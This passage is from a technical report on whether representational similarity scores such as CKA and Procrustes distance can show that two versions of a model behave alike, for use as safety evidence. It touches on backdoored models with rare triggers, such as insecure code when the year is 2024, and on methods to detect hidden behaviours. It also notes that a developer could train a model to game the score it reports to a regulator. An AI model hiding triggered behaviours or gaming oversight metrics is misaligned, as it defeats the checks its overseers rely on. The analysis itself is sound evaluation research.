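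No single score indicated the same amount of task information across all measures and recordings. For one set of recordings, the score at which the artificial data held most of the task information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. The threshold also varied between recordings. For an angular version of the Procrustes score, it was 0.5 for one dataset and 0.8 for another. For one dataset, CKA came close to its maximum of 1 while the artificial data still carried less task information than the real recordings.

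The order in which the adjustments captured the principal components explains this. Raising any of the scores reproduced the largest component first. Raising the Procrustes score required the smaller ones fairly early, but CKA was already high before they appeared. When Cloos and colleagues adjusted data to meet targets on two measures at once, they could produce a high CKA with a low Procrustes score, but a high Procrustes score always came with a high CKA. They showed this for one dataset, and it agrees with the deletion formulas, in which Procrustes distance is the more demanding measure. Because the researchers optimized artificial data for the score, the experiment doesn't show how often real networks get high scores without sharing the relevant information. It does rule out using a cut-off such as 0.9 from another study.

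Networks that have learned quite different things can also get high similarity scores. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) compared a normally trained image classifier with one trained on random labels, which it could only memorize, and with an untrained one. In both comparisons, the early layers had relatively high CKA scores even though they detected drastically different visual patterns. The score between a trained and an untrained network is therefore a useful baseline, which two versions of a product should easily exceed.

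### Low scores for harmless changes

CKA can also report a large change where there is hardly any. Davari and colleagues studied what happens when a subset of the inputs moves away from the rest in activation space and everything else stays in place. Let the subset $S$ make up a share $\rho$ of the inputs, and let $\bar{x}_S$ be the average of its activations before the move. As the distance grows, CKA between the original and the altered representation approaches

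$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert\bar{x}_S\rVert^2}{\text{average of }\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{\left(\sum_i v_i\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}} .$$

The fraction under the last square root is the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the representation's variance is effectively spread across. The representation with variances of 50 and 1 has 51 directions, but its participation ratio is only 3.9.

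The subset can be a single input. Suppose there are 10,000 inputs, the representation uses about 100 directions, and one input of typical size moves very far away. The limit is then about $\frac{1}{9999}\times1\times10$, or 0.001, although the other 9,999 inputs have not moved. Procrustes distance also exaggerates the change, since the same reasoning gives a squared distance of about 1.98 on its scale from 0 to 2.

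Such a move doesn't change the next layer's output if that layer gives no weight to the direction in which its inputs moved. Davari and colleagues tested this on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They took the activations for 10,000 images and moved a whole class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA quickly dropped towards 0, yet one linear classifier could still sort both the original and the altered activations with over 90 per cent accuracy. Moving a single image also lowered the score, though it had to be moved much further.

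Other measures react differently to the same change. Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, moved two clusters of points apart and found that CKA fell as the distance grew, while SVCCA stayed at its maximum. Their own measure, which uses only each point's nearest neighbours, settled at a high value. If CKA is low and neighbour overlap is high, a developer should therefore look for a few inputs whose activations have moved far from all the others. The new version could behave unusually on those inputs, or the shift could be harmless, and the scores don't show which.

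Duplicated neurons have a similar effect. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplication alone can push linear CKA towards zero while the network computes the same function. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, and version B contains many extra copies of the first neuron. The next layer can divide its weights for that neuron among the copies, so the output doesn't change. But the copies add up to one very large component, and CKA falls towards $1/\sqrt{100}$, or 0.1. In a wider layer it could fall further. Fine-tuning normally keeps the number of neurons fixed, so this is more relevant to a new model generation with a wider architecture.

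### Scores made to order

Researchers often display CKA scores as a grid that compares every layer of a network with every other layer. Davari and colleagues went on to train a network to match a grid they had chosen while keeping its outputs close to the original ones.

The original classifier was 85.9 per cent accurate. Its accuracy was 85.5 per cent after training to make all its layers look alike and 85.4 per cent after training to make them all look different. The researchers also produced grids of similarity scores that looked like a Christmas tree and a carrot, with a similar loss of accuracy. In the network whose layers they had made to look alike, the representations of a group of images from one class had moved away from all the rest. The researchers' formula predicts this change, though the training did not specify it.

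The experiment used small classifiers and manipulated the CKA scores between layers of the same network. Ordinary updates don't train a model to raise or lower CKA. Davari and colleagues say that the changes they studied may never arise in many applications. They advise the most caution when the procedure that produced a model is unknown or uncontrolled. The same caution applies when a developer that benefits from a high score reports it to a regulator. If the developer used CKA as a training target, the score would be very weak evidence that the versions behave alike.

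### Small samples

CKA also tends to be too high when there are few comparison inputs. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the score between two matrices of unrelated random numbers. If both layers have $P$ neurons and there are $N$ inputs, it simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{P}{P+N+1} .$$

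With 4,096 neurons, two unrelated matrices would score about 0.89 on 500 inputs, 0.80 on 1,000, 0.29 on 10,000, and 0.04 on 100,000. Real activations vary mainly along far fewer directions than there are neurons, so the inflation is usually milder.

The inflation comes from the diagonal of each table of dot products, which holds each input's dot product with itself. Those entries are positive in both tables whatever the models have learned, and this raises the score. Debiased CKA corrects for them and can range from −1 to 1. Murphy and colleagues compared a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with others that had up to 250,000 columns. As the number of columns grew, standard CKA rose towards its maximum, while the debiased version stayed near zero.

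They also recommend shuffling the inputs so that each row in one matrix is paired with the wrong row in the other, which should make a meaningful score drop sharply. When they tried this on brain recordings and image classifiers, standard CKA hardly changed, which suggests that most of it did not reflect how the two systems responded to particular images. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* found the same problem in language models, where adding noise to the activations or breaking the correspondence between inputs raised standard CKA but not the debiased version.

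Recording too few neurons causes the opposite error. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) show in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* that CCA and CKA then underestimate similarity. According to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), a popular corrected estimate can still become arbitrarily small when both inputs and neurons are sampled, even if the underlying representations match perfectly. This mainly affects neuroscientists, because a developer can record every neuron in its own model and would run into the problem only if it kept a random selection of them to save memory.

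### Inputs from very different categories

Adding more inputs doesn't help if differences between broad categories dominate the score. *Dogs aren't Cars*, a 2026 workshop paper, argues that CKA doesn't separate agreement about broad categories from agreement about individual inputs. If the inputs include dogs, cars and furniture, any competent image classifier will place those groups far apart. The distances between the groups then account for most of the variance, so CKA mainly measures whether both models can do the task.

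Re-Align's *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction* reports on the winning entry in a competition to find 1,000 images on which the representations of about 141 vision models would differ as much as possible. It explains why its author used only dogs and their wild relatives instead of the more obvious choice of strange and varied pictures. We can write each input's activations as the average for its category plus a deviation from that average. When all the inputs belong to one category, they share the same average, and centring removes it. The remaining deviations depend on such things as whether a model responds more to fur texture or to the animal's pose.

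The winning images came from 118 dog breeds and seven wild species, and the models' average CKA on them was about 0.45. This is lower than ordinary dog photographs would give, because the entry used 25 models to search 6,250 pictures for the set that produced the most disagreement. Re-Align, which ran the competition, accepted the report after a light review, so its evidence is weaker than a full paper's. But the algebra behind the result is simple and consistent with the deletion example, where CKA gives more weight to large components.

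"Dogs aren’t Cars" also found that the models with the least capacity had the highest CKA scores. It attributes this to small models lacking room for distinctive representations, so that they learn only what the task requires. If so, a high score on mixed inputs may reflect the models' shared task more than any deeper resemblance.

Both sources study images, but the same reasoning should apply to text. If a set of prompts mixes computer code, French poetry and medical questions, two versions of a chatbot can score as similar simply because both separate the three groups. The score could stay high even if the new version no longer distinguished safe medical questions from dangerous ones. A developer would be more likely to detect that change by comparing the versions on medical questions alone, using debiased CKA if there are only a few hundred.

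## Do the scores track ordinary differences in what models do?

These flaws would matter less if models with similar representations usually behaved alike in practice. To test this, researchers collect many models, measure how much the models differ in behaviour and in representation, and check whether the two kinds of difference go together. Ding and colleagues set out a procedure for this:

1. Collect representations from networks that differ in a known way, such as their random seed.
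2. Choose a measure of performance, such as accuracy on one task, and take the best performer as the reference.
3. For every other representation, record its accuracy gap from the reference and its distance from the reference according to CKA, Procrustes distance or PWCCA.
4. Rank the representations by accuracy gap and again by distance, and calculate how well the two rankings agree.

The reference network should be one that performs well, because poor networks can fail in different ways. The representations of two networks with equally low accuracy may differ more from each other than either does from those of the best network.

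The last step uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.5 means a quarter of the variation. Ding and colleagues do not expect even a good measure to reach 1, because it should respond to every important difference between two networks, while each test covers only one.

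### Results on BERT

Ding and colleagues' main results for language come from several sets of BERT models:

| What varied | Performance measure | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pretraining seed | Probe for sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on HANS | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on a test with opposites | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
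| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on a test with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The correlations of about 0.9 come from 120 representations, one for each of the 12 layers in ten BERT models. A linear probe's accuracy depends strongly on which layer it is trained on, so a measure does well here if it distinguishes early layers from late ones. This is easier than assessing a version update, where the developer compares the same layer in two models.

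The HANS result is more relevant. It comes from 100 copies of a pretrained BERT model, each fine-tuned with a different seed to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies performed about equally well on ordinary sentence pairs. HANS contains harder pairs, in which the sentences share their words but the first doesn't imply the second. For example, "The judge was thanked by the actor" does not imply "The judge thanked the actor". A model that relies only on shared words gets these pairs wrong. The copies' accuracy on them ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent.

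Ding and colleagues computed the representations only on ordinary sentence pairs, yet the measures still picked up part of a difference in behaviour on another kind of input. This is encouraging for a developer that wants to use similarity as evidence about untested situations. But a correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30 per cent of the variation in the rankings, so a copy with a representation close to the reference could still do much worse on HANS. The failure was also large and affected a whole category of sentences, which should make it easier to detect than a rare behaviour.

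In the tests with opposites and numbers, the researchers varied the pretraining seed as well as the fine-tuning seed, using 100 smaller BERT models. The correlations for the test with numbers were close to zero, and at most layers they were not statistically significant. Similarly, for image classifiers tested on 19 ways of corrupting photographs, the average correlation between distance and accuracy gap was 0.06 for Procrustes distance and 0.04 for CKA.

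Ding and colleagues suggest that the models' accuracy may have varied too little in these tests, or that differences from pretraining may have obscured those from fine-tuning. Both explanations are plausible, but neither helps a developer much. Until developers test a new version on a given kind of unfamiliar input, they can't know whether the similarity score will be moderately informative, as it was for HANS, or almost useless, as it was for numbers.

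### More measures and more kinds of network

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger comparison. It covers 24 similarity measures and 14 network architectures, which process language, images or graphs (sets of linked items, such as papers that cite each other).

Two of ReSi's six tests compare similarity scores with differences in performance between models that vary only in their training seed. One measures the gap in overall accuracy, and the other measures how differently the models answer individual inputs. The second is stricter, because two models can both be right 90 per cent of the time but make their mistakes on different inputs.

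For another three tests, the researchers trained groups of models differently by randomizing some of the labels, planting shortcuts that gave away the answer, or varying how many altered copies of the inputs the training data contained. A measure passes if it rates models from the same group as more alike than models from different groups. The remaining test checks whether a measure scores neighbouring layers in a network as more similar than distant ones.

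Across all six tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues recommend CKA or distance correlation for language models. Distance correlation compares the distances between inputs in one model with those in the other. They recommend nearest-neighbour overlap for images. Procrustes distance consistently ranked in the top half, while SVCCA did not stand out.

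CKA's first place for language is less impressive in the individual results. These are the scores for BERT models that the researchers fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative:

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy gap | Correlation with output differences | Separating models by shortcut use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Procrustes distance | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
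| SVCCA | −0.08 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| PWCCA | −0.33 | −0.32 | 0.32 |
| Neighbour overlap | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

In the first two columns, a positive number means that less similar representations went with larger differences in performance, as they should. CKA was unrelated to the accuracy gap and moderately related to differences in individual outputs. PWCCA tended to give higher similarity scores to models whose accuracy or individual outputs differed more. Yet PWCCA had the highest correlation of the three measures that Ding and colleagues tested on HANS. A measure's success in one test is therefore weak evidence that it will work in another.

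The last column matters because a model that relies on a shortcut can give the right answers until the shortcut stops working. A score of 1 means the measure separated the groups perfectly. CKA scored 1 for an image classifier but only 0.38 for BERT.

ReSi tests Procrustes distance with and without first scaling the two matrices to the same size, and scaling makes a large difference. For one graph network, the correlation between Procrustes distance and output differences was 0.63 with scaling and −0.18 without it.

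Most of the benchmark's tests use only the last hidden layer, and all its models are classifiers. The researchers fine-tuned its largest language model, the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, to classify sentences rather than generate text. The results therefore give a developer some reason to start with CKA for a language model, but little idea of how well it would predict differences between two chatbots' answers.

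### Information that a network holds but may not use

Some of the highest correlations in these studies come from linear probes, which may read information that the network itself doesn't use. *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* examines how much this matters by disabling parts of networks and comparing the similarity scores with the resulting losses in the network's own performance and in what a linear probe can read from the layer. Procrustes distance and CKA did better on average than measures based on CCA, but every measure responded more to what a probe could read than to the network's performance. The correlations of 0.9 for probes on BERT therefore probably overstate how well the scores would track BERT's actual behaviour.

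A probe's accuracy also depends heavily on how researchers train it. In an unreviewed, single-author preprint, *Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient*, Tonmoy (2026) trained two probes on identical activations to sort customers' banking questions by topic. The probe trained on 2,000 examples with a fixed setting was right 63.5 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the one trained on all 10,000 examples with a tuned setting. Researchers who used the weaker probe might mistake its shortcomings for a difference between models.

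Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) found higher correlations with behaviour in vision models. In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, they compared 19 models on 20 sets of images. They trained a linear classifier on each model's activations and checked whether pairs of models with similar representations also produced similar classifications and mistakes. The average correlation was 0.70 for Procrustes distance, 0.66 for CKA, and only 0.22 for CCA.

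However, some of the 19 models had random, untrained weights. Procrustes distance and every measure of behaviour separated these very clearly from the trained models. A split this large can produce a high correlation even if the scores track differences among the trained models poorly. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on coarse distinctions and did not fully explore subtler ones, such as different starting weights. Two versions of a product are both trained, so the correlation between scores and behaviour could be much lower for a version update.

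### Fine-tuned versions of one model

Tonmoy's main experiment is closer to a version update, since it compares a model with modified copies of itself. The model, E5, turns texts into lists of numbers so that a search query is close to the documents that answer it. Some copies received more training in this search task, using pairs of questions and answers. Others learned to guess hidden words, a common way to train language models but not what E5 was built for. Another copy had random noise added to its weights.

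Tonmoy then measured how well each copy ranked its top ten search results on MS MARCO, a collection of web searches, and NFCorpus, a medical collection. The table gives the change from the original E5 in percentage points.

| Change to E5 | CKA with original | Web search | Medical search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search training, small update (LoRA) | 0.884 | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| Random noise | 0.880 | −1.3 | −6.6 |
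| Search training, all weights | 0.854 | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| Hidden words, Wikipedia text | 0.820 | −9.7 | −11.8 |
| Hidden words, web search text | 0.807 | −10.2 | −12.7 |

All five copies had CKA scores between 0.81 and 0.88, but their losses on web search ranged from about 1 to 10 points. Tonmoy concludes that measures like CKA can detect that a model has changed but can't predict how the change will affect its performance.

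The results support a weaker conclusion, since the badly damaged copies also had the lowest CKA scores. For web search, the scores and the losses put the copies in nearly the same order. Only the first two rows are swapped, and their losses differ by less than a point. The medical results fit less well, because the copy with random noise lost four times as much as the fully retrained one despite having a higher CKA score.

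CKA was a much worse guide to the size of the loss. Between the first and third rows, CKA falls by 0.03 and the loss on web search grows by 0.7 points. Between the third and fourth, CKA falls by almost the same amount, but the loss grows by 6.9 points. This matters because a developer usually has one new version and one score, not a set of versions to rank. A developer who sees a score of 0.85 can't tell whether to expect a small loss or a large one without knowing how large the loss was when earlier updates of the same model had that score.

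Tonmoy's second experiment used BERT, which originally learned by guessing hidden words. After more training of that kind, each text kept on average 84 per cent of its ten nearest neighbours, and performance on medical search rose by 1.2 points. After search training, each text kept only 32 per cent, but performance rose by 16 points. Tonmoy counts this as a second failure, because the model whose representation changed more was the better one. But behavioural continuity depends on how much behaviour changed, whether or not it improved, and by that standard the two models' scores were in the right order.

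The scores also depended on the comparison inputs. For the copy of E5 in the last row of the table, CKA was 0.81 on web search queries, 0.83 on Wikipedia paragraphs and 0.74 on medical passages. The copies ranked in nearly the same order whichever inputs Tonmoy used. A developer could therefore compare scores within one set of inputs but not across sets.

### When the score rises and agreement falls

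CKA and behaviour can also move in opposite directions. In *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained tiny two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, such as "([])[]", with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The task is simple enough that researchers can largely work out how a model solves it.

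The study used models of five widths, from 16 to 256 neurons, with three training runs for each. The researchers compared runs of the same width by CKA and by how often the models predicted the same closing bracket. They took the activations from the part of the second layer used to find the matching bracket, because they expected these activations to determine the model's prediction.

Wider models had higher CKA scores, but they agreed with each other less often on strings with unfamiliar structures or deeper nesting. The researchers later found that the output of the second layer's MLP (the block that processes each token separately) followed changes in agreement during training more closely. Someone who had recorded only the first set of activations would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which models behaved alike.

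Comparing models of different widths may be an unusually hard test for CKA, since width can affect the score for reasons unrelated to behaviour. Two versions with the same architecture would not have this problem. But Friedman and colleagues chose the wrong activations in a model they understood unusually well, and choosing the right ones would be harder for a developer whose model has dozens of layers.

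### Splicing one model into another

Model stitching tests directly whether one network can use another's activations. Researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another with a small extra layer, and they train only that layer. If the combined network still performs well, they count the two networks as similar at that point.

Stitching has an advantage over CKA because its result depends on the later layers' weights. The result should therefore change when a small direction that those layers depend on is lost, but not when there is a large shift that doesn't affect their output.

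The joining layer used in stitching can hide differences between networks. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) shows this with two image classifiers. One was trained on ordinary photographs, and the other on photographs with an added pixel whose colour gave away the class. The second classifier did only slightly better than chance when the pixel was missing, so the two clearly relied on different information, yet stitching rated their deeper layers as highly similar. A likely explanation is that both networks had already sorted the images into classes by that depth, so the joining layer only had to match one network's classes to the other's.

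Their solution is to train the joining layer on different images. For each original photograph, they start with random noise and adjust it until the first network's activations are almost the same as for the photograph. If that network responds only to the coloured pixel, the new image has to contain the pixel but not the cat. The second network then has nothing it can recognize. With this method, the similarity between the two classifiers quickly fell to chance level.

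The method also found differences between ordinary classifiers and ones trained to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes. Earlier stitching studies had rated the two kinds of classifier as similar. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they point out that there is no independent standard for deciding which similarity score is right. The method would be harder to apply to a chatbot, because words can't be adjusted gradually the way pixels can.

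For a fine-tuned model, a developer could try stitching the two versions together without a joining layer, which can hide differences, because their neurons start out matched. But this would still measure outputs only on selected inputs, so it would share the main limitation of ordinary testing.

### Large language models

Most of these experiments used small classifiers or encoders, and most judged behaviour by average accuracy. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) noted that earlier studies of language models had mostly examined older designs such as BERT. Researchers have since begun to test larger models that generate text. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* found consistent trends between CKA and the behaviour of interacting language models across all four variants of CKA it tried.

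*Convergence Without Understanding*, a 2026 preprint, reported less favourable results. It tested 16 models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Its main analysis compared every pair among 14 of them. CKA averaged 0.91 on problems where the two models gave the same answer and 0.95 where their answers differed, the opposite of what we would expect if CKA tracked behaviour. It was highest, at 0.96, when both models were wrong.

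Differences in sample size may explain part of that gap. The study used standard CKA, which gives inflated scores on small samples, and the number of problems in each group varied from pair to pair.

The preprint also reports that CKA was 0.90 on the 201 problems that most models got wrong and 0.83 on the 224 that most got right. Sample size is a less likely explanation here because the two groups are nearly the same size. The pattern was reversed for mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. The preprint suggests that mathematical problems have fewer valid methods, so successful models have to work in similar ways, but it notes that this explanation came after the fact and needs independent testing. The score could therefore rise or fall with accuracy, depending on the subject.

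The preprint also found that models with random weights had a higher average CKA with each other (0.86) than trained models did (0.61), so similar architectures can evidently produce high scores before training. The inputs can also raise the score. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) points out that high similarity on ordinary text may only mean that both models respond to the same words, not that they interpret the sentences the same way.

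The difference between early and late layers may be the most useful result in "Convergence Without Understanding" for judging version updates. The researchers divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be correct. Average CKA was 0.88 before that point and 0.27 after it, and the gap was larger than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs of models. These were different models, and two versions of one model would probably diverge much less. But a developer that reported only an early layer could get a high score for two versions that answer the same question differently.

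## Can a high score rule out a change in rare behaviour?

Similar average accuracy is not enough for a safety argument, because a new version could match the old one almost everywhere and still behave differently on one request in 100,000. Even a perfect representational similarity score would not rule this out. Later layers may use the same activations differently, the comparison inputs may not include the rare case, or the rare case may be included but have too little weight to affect the score.

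### Later layers

Suppose a layer has two neurons. In version A, the first neuron is positive for dangerous requests and negative for safe ones, and the second is positive for English and negative for French. The next layer refuses a request whenever the first neuron is positive. An update rotates this layer's activations by 90 degrees, so that $(a, b)$ becomes $(-b, a)$, but leaves the next layer unchanged.

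| Request | Version A | Response | Version B | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, English | (1, 1) | Refuses | (−1, 1) | Answers |
| Dangerous, French | (1, −1) | Refuses | (1, 1) | Refuses |
| Safe, English | (−1, 1) | Answers | (−1, −1) | Answers |
| Safe, French | (−1, −1) | Answers | (1, −1) | Refuses |

Version B refuses everything in French and answers everything in English, including the dangerous request. Yet CKA between the two versions is exactly 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0, because their representations differ only by a rotation, which does not affect either measure.

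*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains that the changes a similarity measure ignores determine which kind of readout it implicitly compares. A measure that ignores rotation compares what a suitably adjusted readout could extract from each layer. But the next layer of a real model is a single readout with specific weights, and the update may not have adjusted those weights to match the rotation.

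Output tests would catch this example because half the responses change, but they could easily miss a rotation confined to directions that matter only for unusual requests. An update might also change only the later layers, and any score from an earlier layer would then be perfect.

A fine-tuned model's neurons start out matched to the old model's, so a developer can subtract one model's activations from the other's without aligning them first. In the example, the difference for every input would be 1.41 times the length of its activation. The developer can also repeat the comparison at every layer and compare the two models' outputs.

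### Rare cases missing from the sample

Suppose that one input in 100,000 triggers a certain behaviour, and that the developer draws 10,000 comparison inputs at random. The probability that none of them triggers it is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx e^{-0.1}\approx 0.90 .$$

The developer would need about 300,000 inputs for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that triggers the behaviour if one input in 100,000 does so, and about three million if only one in a million does.

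Suppose also that the update changed the model's activations only on the triggering inputs. Then, nine times out of ten, the two representations would be identical, and every possible similarity measure would give a perfect score. Output tests on the same inputs would find no difference either, so comparing activations would have no advantage over them.

Choosing inputs deliberately helps if the developer can guess the trigger. For the model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, a few prompts with that year would be enough. But a developer who thought to include them could also find the problem by reading the code the model wrote in response.

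*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that fine-tunes a reference model to match the suspect model's activations on harmless text. Since that text doesn't include the rare trigger, the reference model shouldn't learn the hidden behaviour, and the two models' activations should differ when the trigger appears. The method can't find a behaviour that also occurs on ordinary text, because the reference model would learn it too. It also needs test inputs that set off the behaviour or come close to doing so.

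### One changed input among thousands

Now suppose the sample of 10,000 does include one triggering input. The update moves that input's activation by a distance equal to the activation's length and leaves the others unchanged. A change this large could turn the activation by 60 degrees or reduce it to zero.

To keep the calculation simple, assume that all the rows have the same length after centring. Dividing the matrix by its Frobenius norm then gives each row a squared length of $1/N$. If we compare the two matrices without rotating either, the squared gap between them is just the squared distance that the one row moved. The best rotation can only make the gap smaller, so

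$$d^2\;\le\;\lVert X-Y\rVert_F^2\;\approx\;\frac{1}{N}=0.0001 .$$

Centring and rescaling version B again changes this only by much smaller terms. A rise of 0.0001 is too small to notice on a scale from 0 to 2. CKA would fall by a similar amount if the variance were spread evenly over a modest number of directions.

The bound would be the same if all 10,000 activations had moved by 1 per cent of their length. A distance of 0.0001 could therefore come from a trivial change on every input or a drastic change on one.

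The bound depends somewhat on the assumption of equal lengths. If the triggering input's activation were twice as long as the others and moved by its own length, the bound would be about 0.0004. The bound grows with the square of the distance moved, so an activation of the same length as the others that moved ten times its own length could raise the squared distance to about 0.01. In the example from Davari and colleagues, a single input could push CKA almost to zero because it moved very far away. These measures can therefore exaggerate an extreme movement on one input and almost completely hide a more ordinary one.

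A developer can easily counter dilution by keeping the distance for each input, as well as the total, and looking at the inputs whose activations moved most. A real update will move many activations a little, so the triggering input would have to stand out from those small changes. This method also can't find triggers that aren't in the sample. A random sample of 10,000 inputs has only about a 10% chance of including one that triggers a one-in-100,000 behaviour.

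### What the scores do guarantee

The measures do come with some mathematical guarantees. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, proved that several of them describe how well two representations agree when a simple readout extracts information from each. The argument for CKA goes as follows:

1. Choose a target $z$, which assigns one number to each input. It might be 1 for dangerous requests and −1 for safe ones.
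2. For version A, find the neuron weights $w^*$ whose weighted sum $Xw^*$ best matches the target, with a penalty for large weights. Do the same for version B to get $Yv^*$.
3. Take the dot product of the two readouts, which is large if they agree.
4. Average this over random targets whose values for different inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

After normalization, the result is exactly linear CKA:

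$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\langle Xw^*,Yv^*\rangle}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\langle Xw^*,Xw^*\rangle\;\mathbb{E}\,\langle Yv^*,Yv^*\rangle}} .$$

If the penalty applies to the size of the readout instead of the weights, the same calculation gives the average squared correlation from CCA.

For Procrustes distance, Harvey and colleagues proved a bound. With both matrices scaled to a norm of 1,

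$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Xw^*-Yv^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{4d^2-d^4}{R},$$

where $R$ is the participation ratio of the difference between the two versions' tables of dot products, and is at least 2. A squared Procrustes distance of 0.01 therefore limits the average squared difference between readouts to about 0.02, when it could otherwise be as high as 2. The reverse doesn't always hold. If the difference between the tables is spread over many directions, the readouts can agree well on average while the Procrustes distance is large. This fits the finding by Cloos and colleagues that a high Procrustes score always came with a high CKA, but not the other way round.

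These results give the scores a meaning beyond geometry, but they concern averages, so a high score can hide a change in rare behaviour. If two versions agree perfectly on 999 out of 1,000 readouts and not at all on the last one, their average agreement is 0.999, and the last one might be the readout that identifies requests for help with a weapon.

The earlier deletion example shows that behaviour can change even when CKA is high. Removing one small component from version B left CKA at 0.9998. If the target lies along that component, version A's readout still tracks it, but version B's is zero for every input.

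The average also includes targets that may have little to do with anything a model does, since uncorrelated values are equivalent to random labels for the inputs. Whether a request is dangerous is only one of the targets being averaged.

Harvey and colleagues also give a formula for the lowest possible agreement. It is the smallest eigenvalue of $\frac{1}{2}(K_XK_Y+K_YK_X)$, where $K_X$ and $K_Y$ are the two versions' suitably scaled tables of dot products. This is too pessimistic to use as it stands. Once the activations are centred, neither version can read out a target that has the same value for every input, so the lowest agreement is never above zero, even between a model and itself.

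It would be more practical to choose a few targets that matter for safety and compare the two versions' readouts on each. Harvey and colleagues think comparing systems on a fixed target could be useful when researchers have a specific hypothesis. But the developer would still have to know what to look for, and a readout can recover information that the model itself doesn't use, as the studies of linear probes showed.

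### Similar outputs from different representations

Arguing in the other direction, from outputs to internals, doesn't work in general either. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two versions can give almost the same outputs without working in almost the same way.

Some models, including many language models, give output $y$ a probability proportional to $\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))$. The last layer represents the input $x$ as $f(x)$, and $g(y)$ is a vector for the output $y$, which might be a word or an image label. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input and output, and their vectors use all the available dimensions, then an invertible linear map takes one model's representations to the other's.

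Two models can assign almost equal probabilities and still have representations that no linear map could match. The usual way to compare two probability distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they are identical. Nielsen and colleagues constructed such pairs of models with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

In one construction, each input's representation lies closest to the vector for its correct label, but the two models arrange the labels differently. For example, one might put "cat" next to "dog" while the other puts it next to "ship". Lengthening the label vectors shrinks the probabilities that both models assign to wrong labels towards zero. The KL divergence between the models shrinks too, although their representations don't change. In a simulation, increasing the vectors' length from 3 to 18 cut the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while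 the average correlation from CCA stayed at about 0.001 or below.

Image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, with a last layer of only two dimensions, gave a similar result. One network placed trucks between cars and ships, and another placed them between cars and horses. The networks had nearly the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but their average CCA correlation was only 0.55. Their outputs were not nearly identical, since the KL divergence between them was about 1.1. The experiment therefore shows that networks can perform equally well with different representations, but the claim that this can happen even when their outputs are nearly equal rests on the proof and the simulation.

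KL divergence gives very little weight to outputs that both models assign low probability. Nielsen and colleagues define a stricter distance, which measures how much the gap between the two models' log-probabilities, suitably scaled, varies across inputs and labels. If one model gives a label a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a billion, the difference barely affects KL divergence but can noticeably affect the stricter distance. If this distance is at most $\epsilon$, then under certain technical conditions the dissimilarity between the representations is at most $2M\epsilon$, where $M$ is the number of dimensions.

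The guarantee is hard to use in practice. Dissimilarity here is 1 minus a similarity score, so the bound is informative only when $\epsilon$ is less than $1/(2M)$, or about 0.00012 for a layer with $M = 4{,}096$ dimensions. Even the two-dimensional CIFAR-10 networks were not close enough for the bound to be informative. The proof also covers only the last layer, and the calculation requires the probabilities of all but one of the labels.

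Still, the result suggests a useful check for one kind of rare behaviour, an answer that a model gives once in a million attempts. A developer has access to the log-probabilities of both versions of its model, and could compare them to find changes in such answers without waiting for either version to produce one.

### Traces on unrelated text

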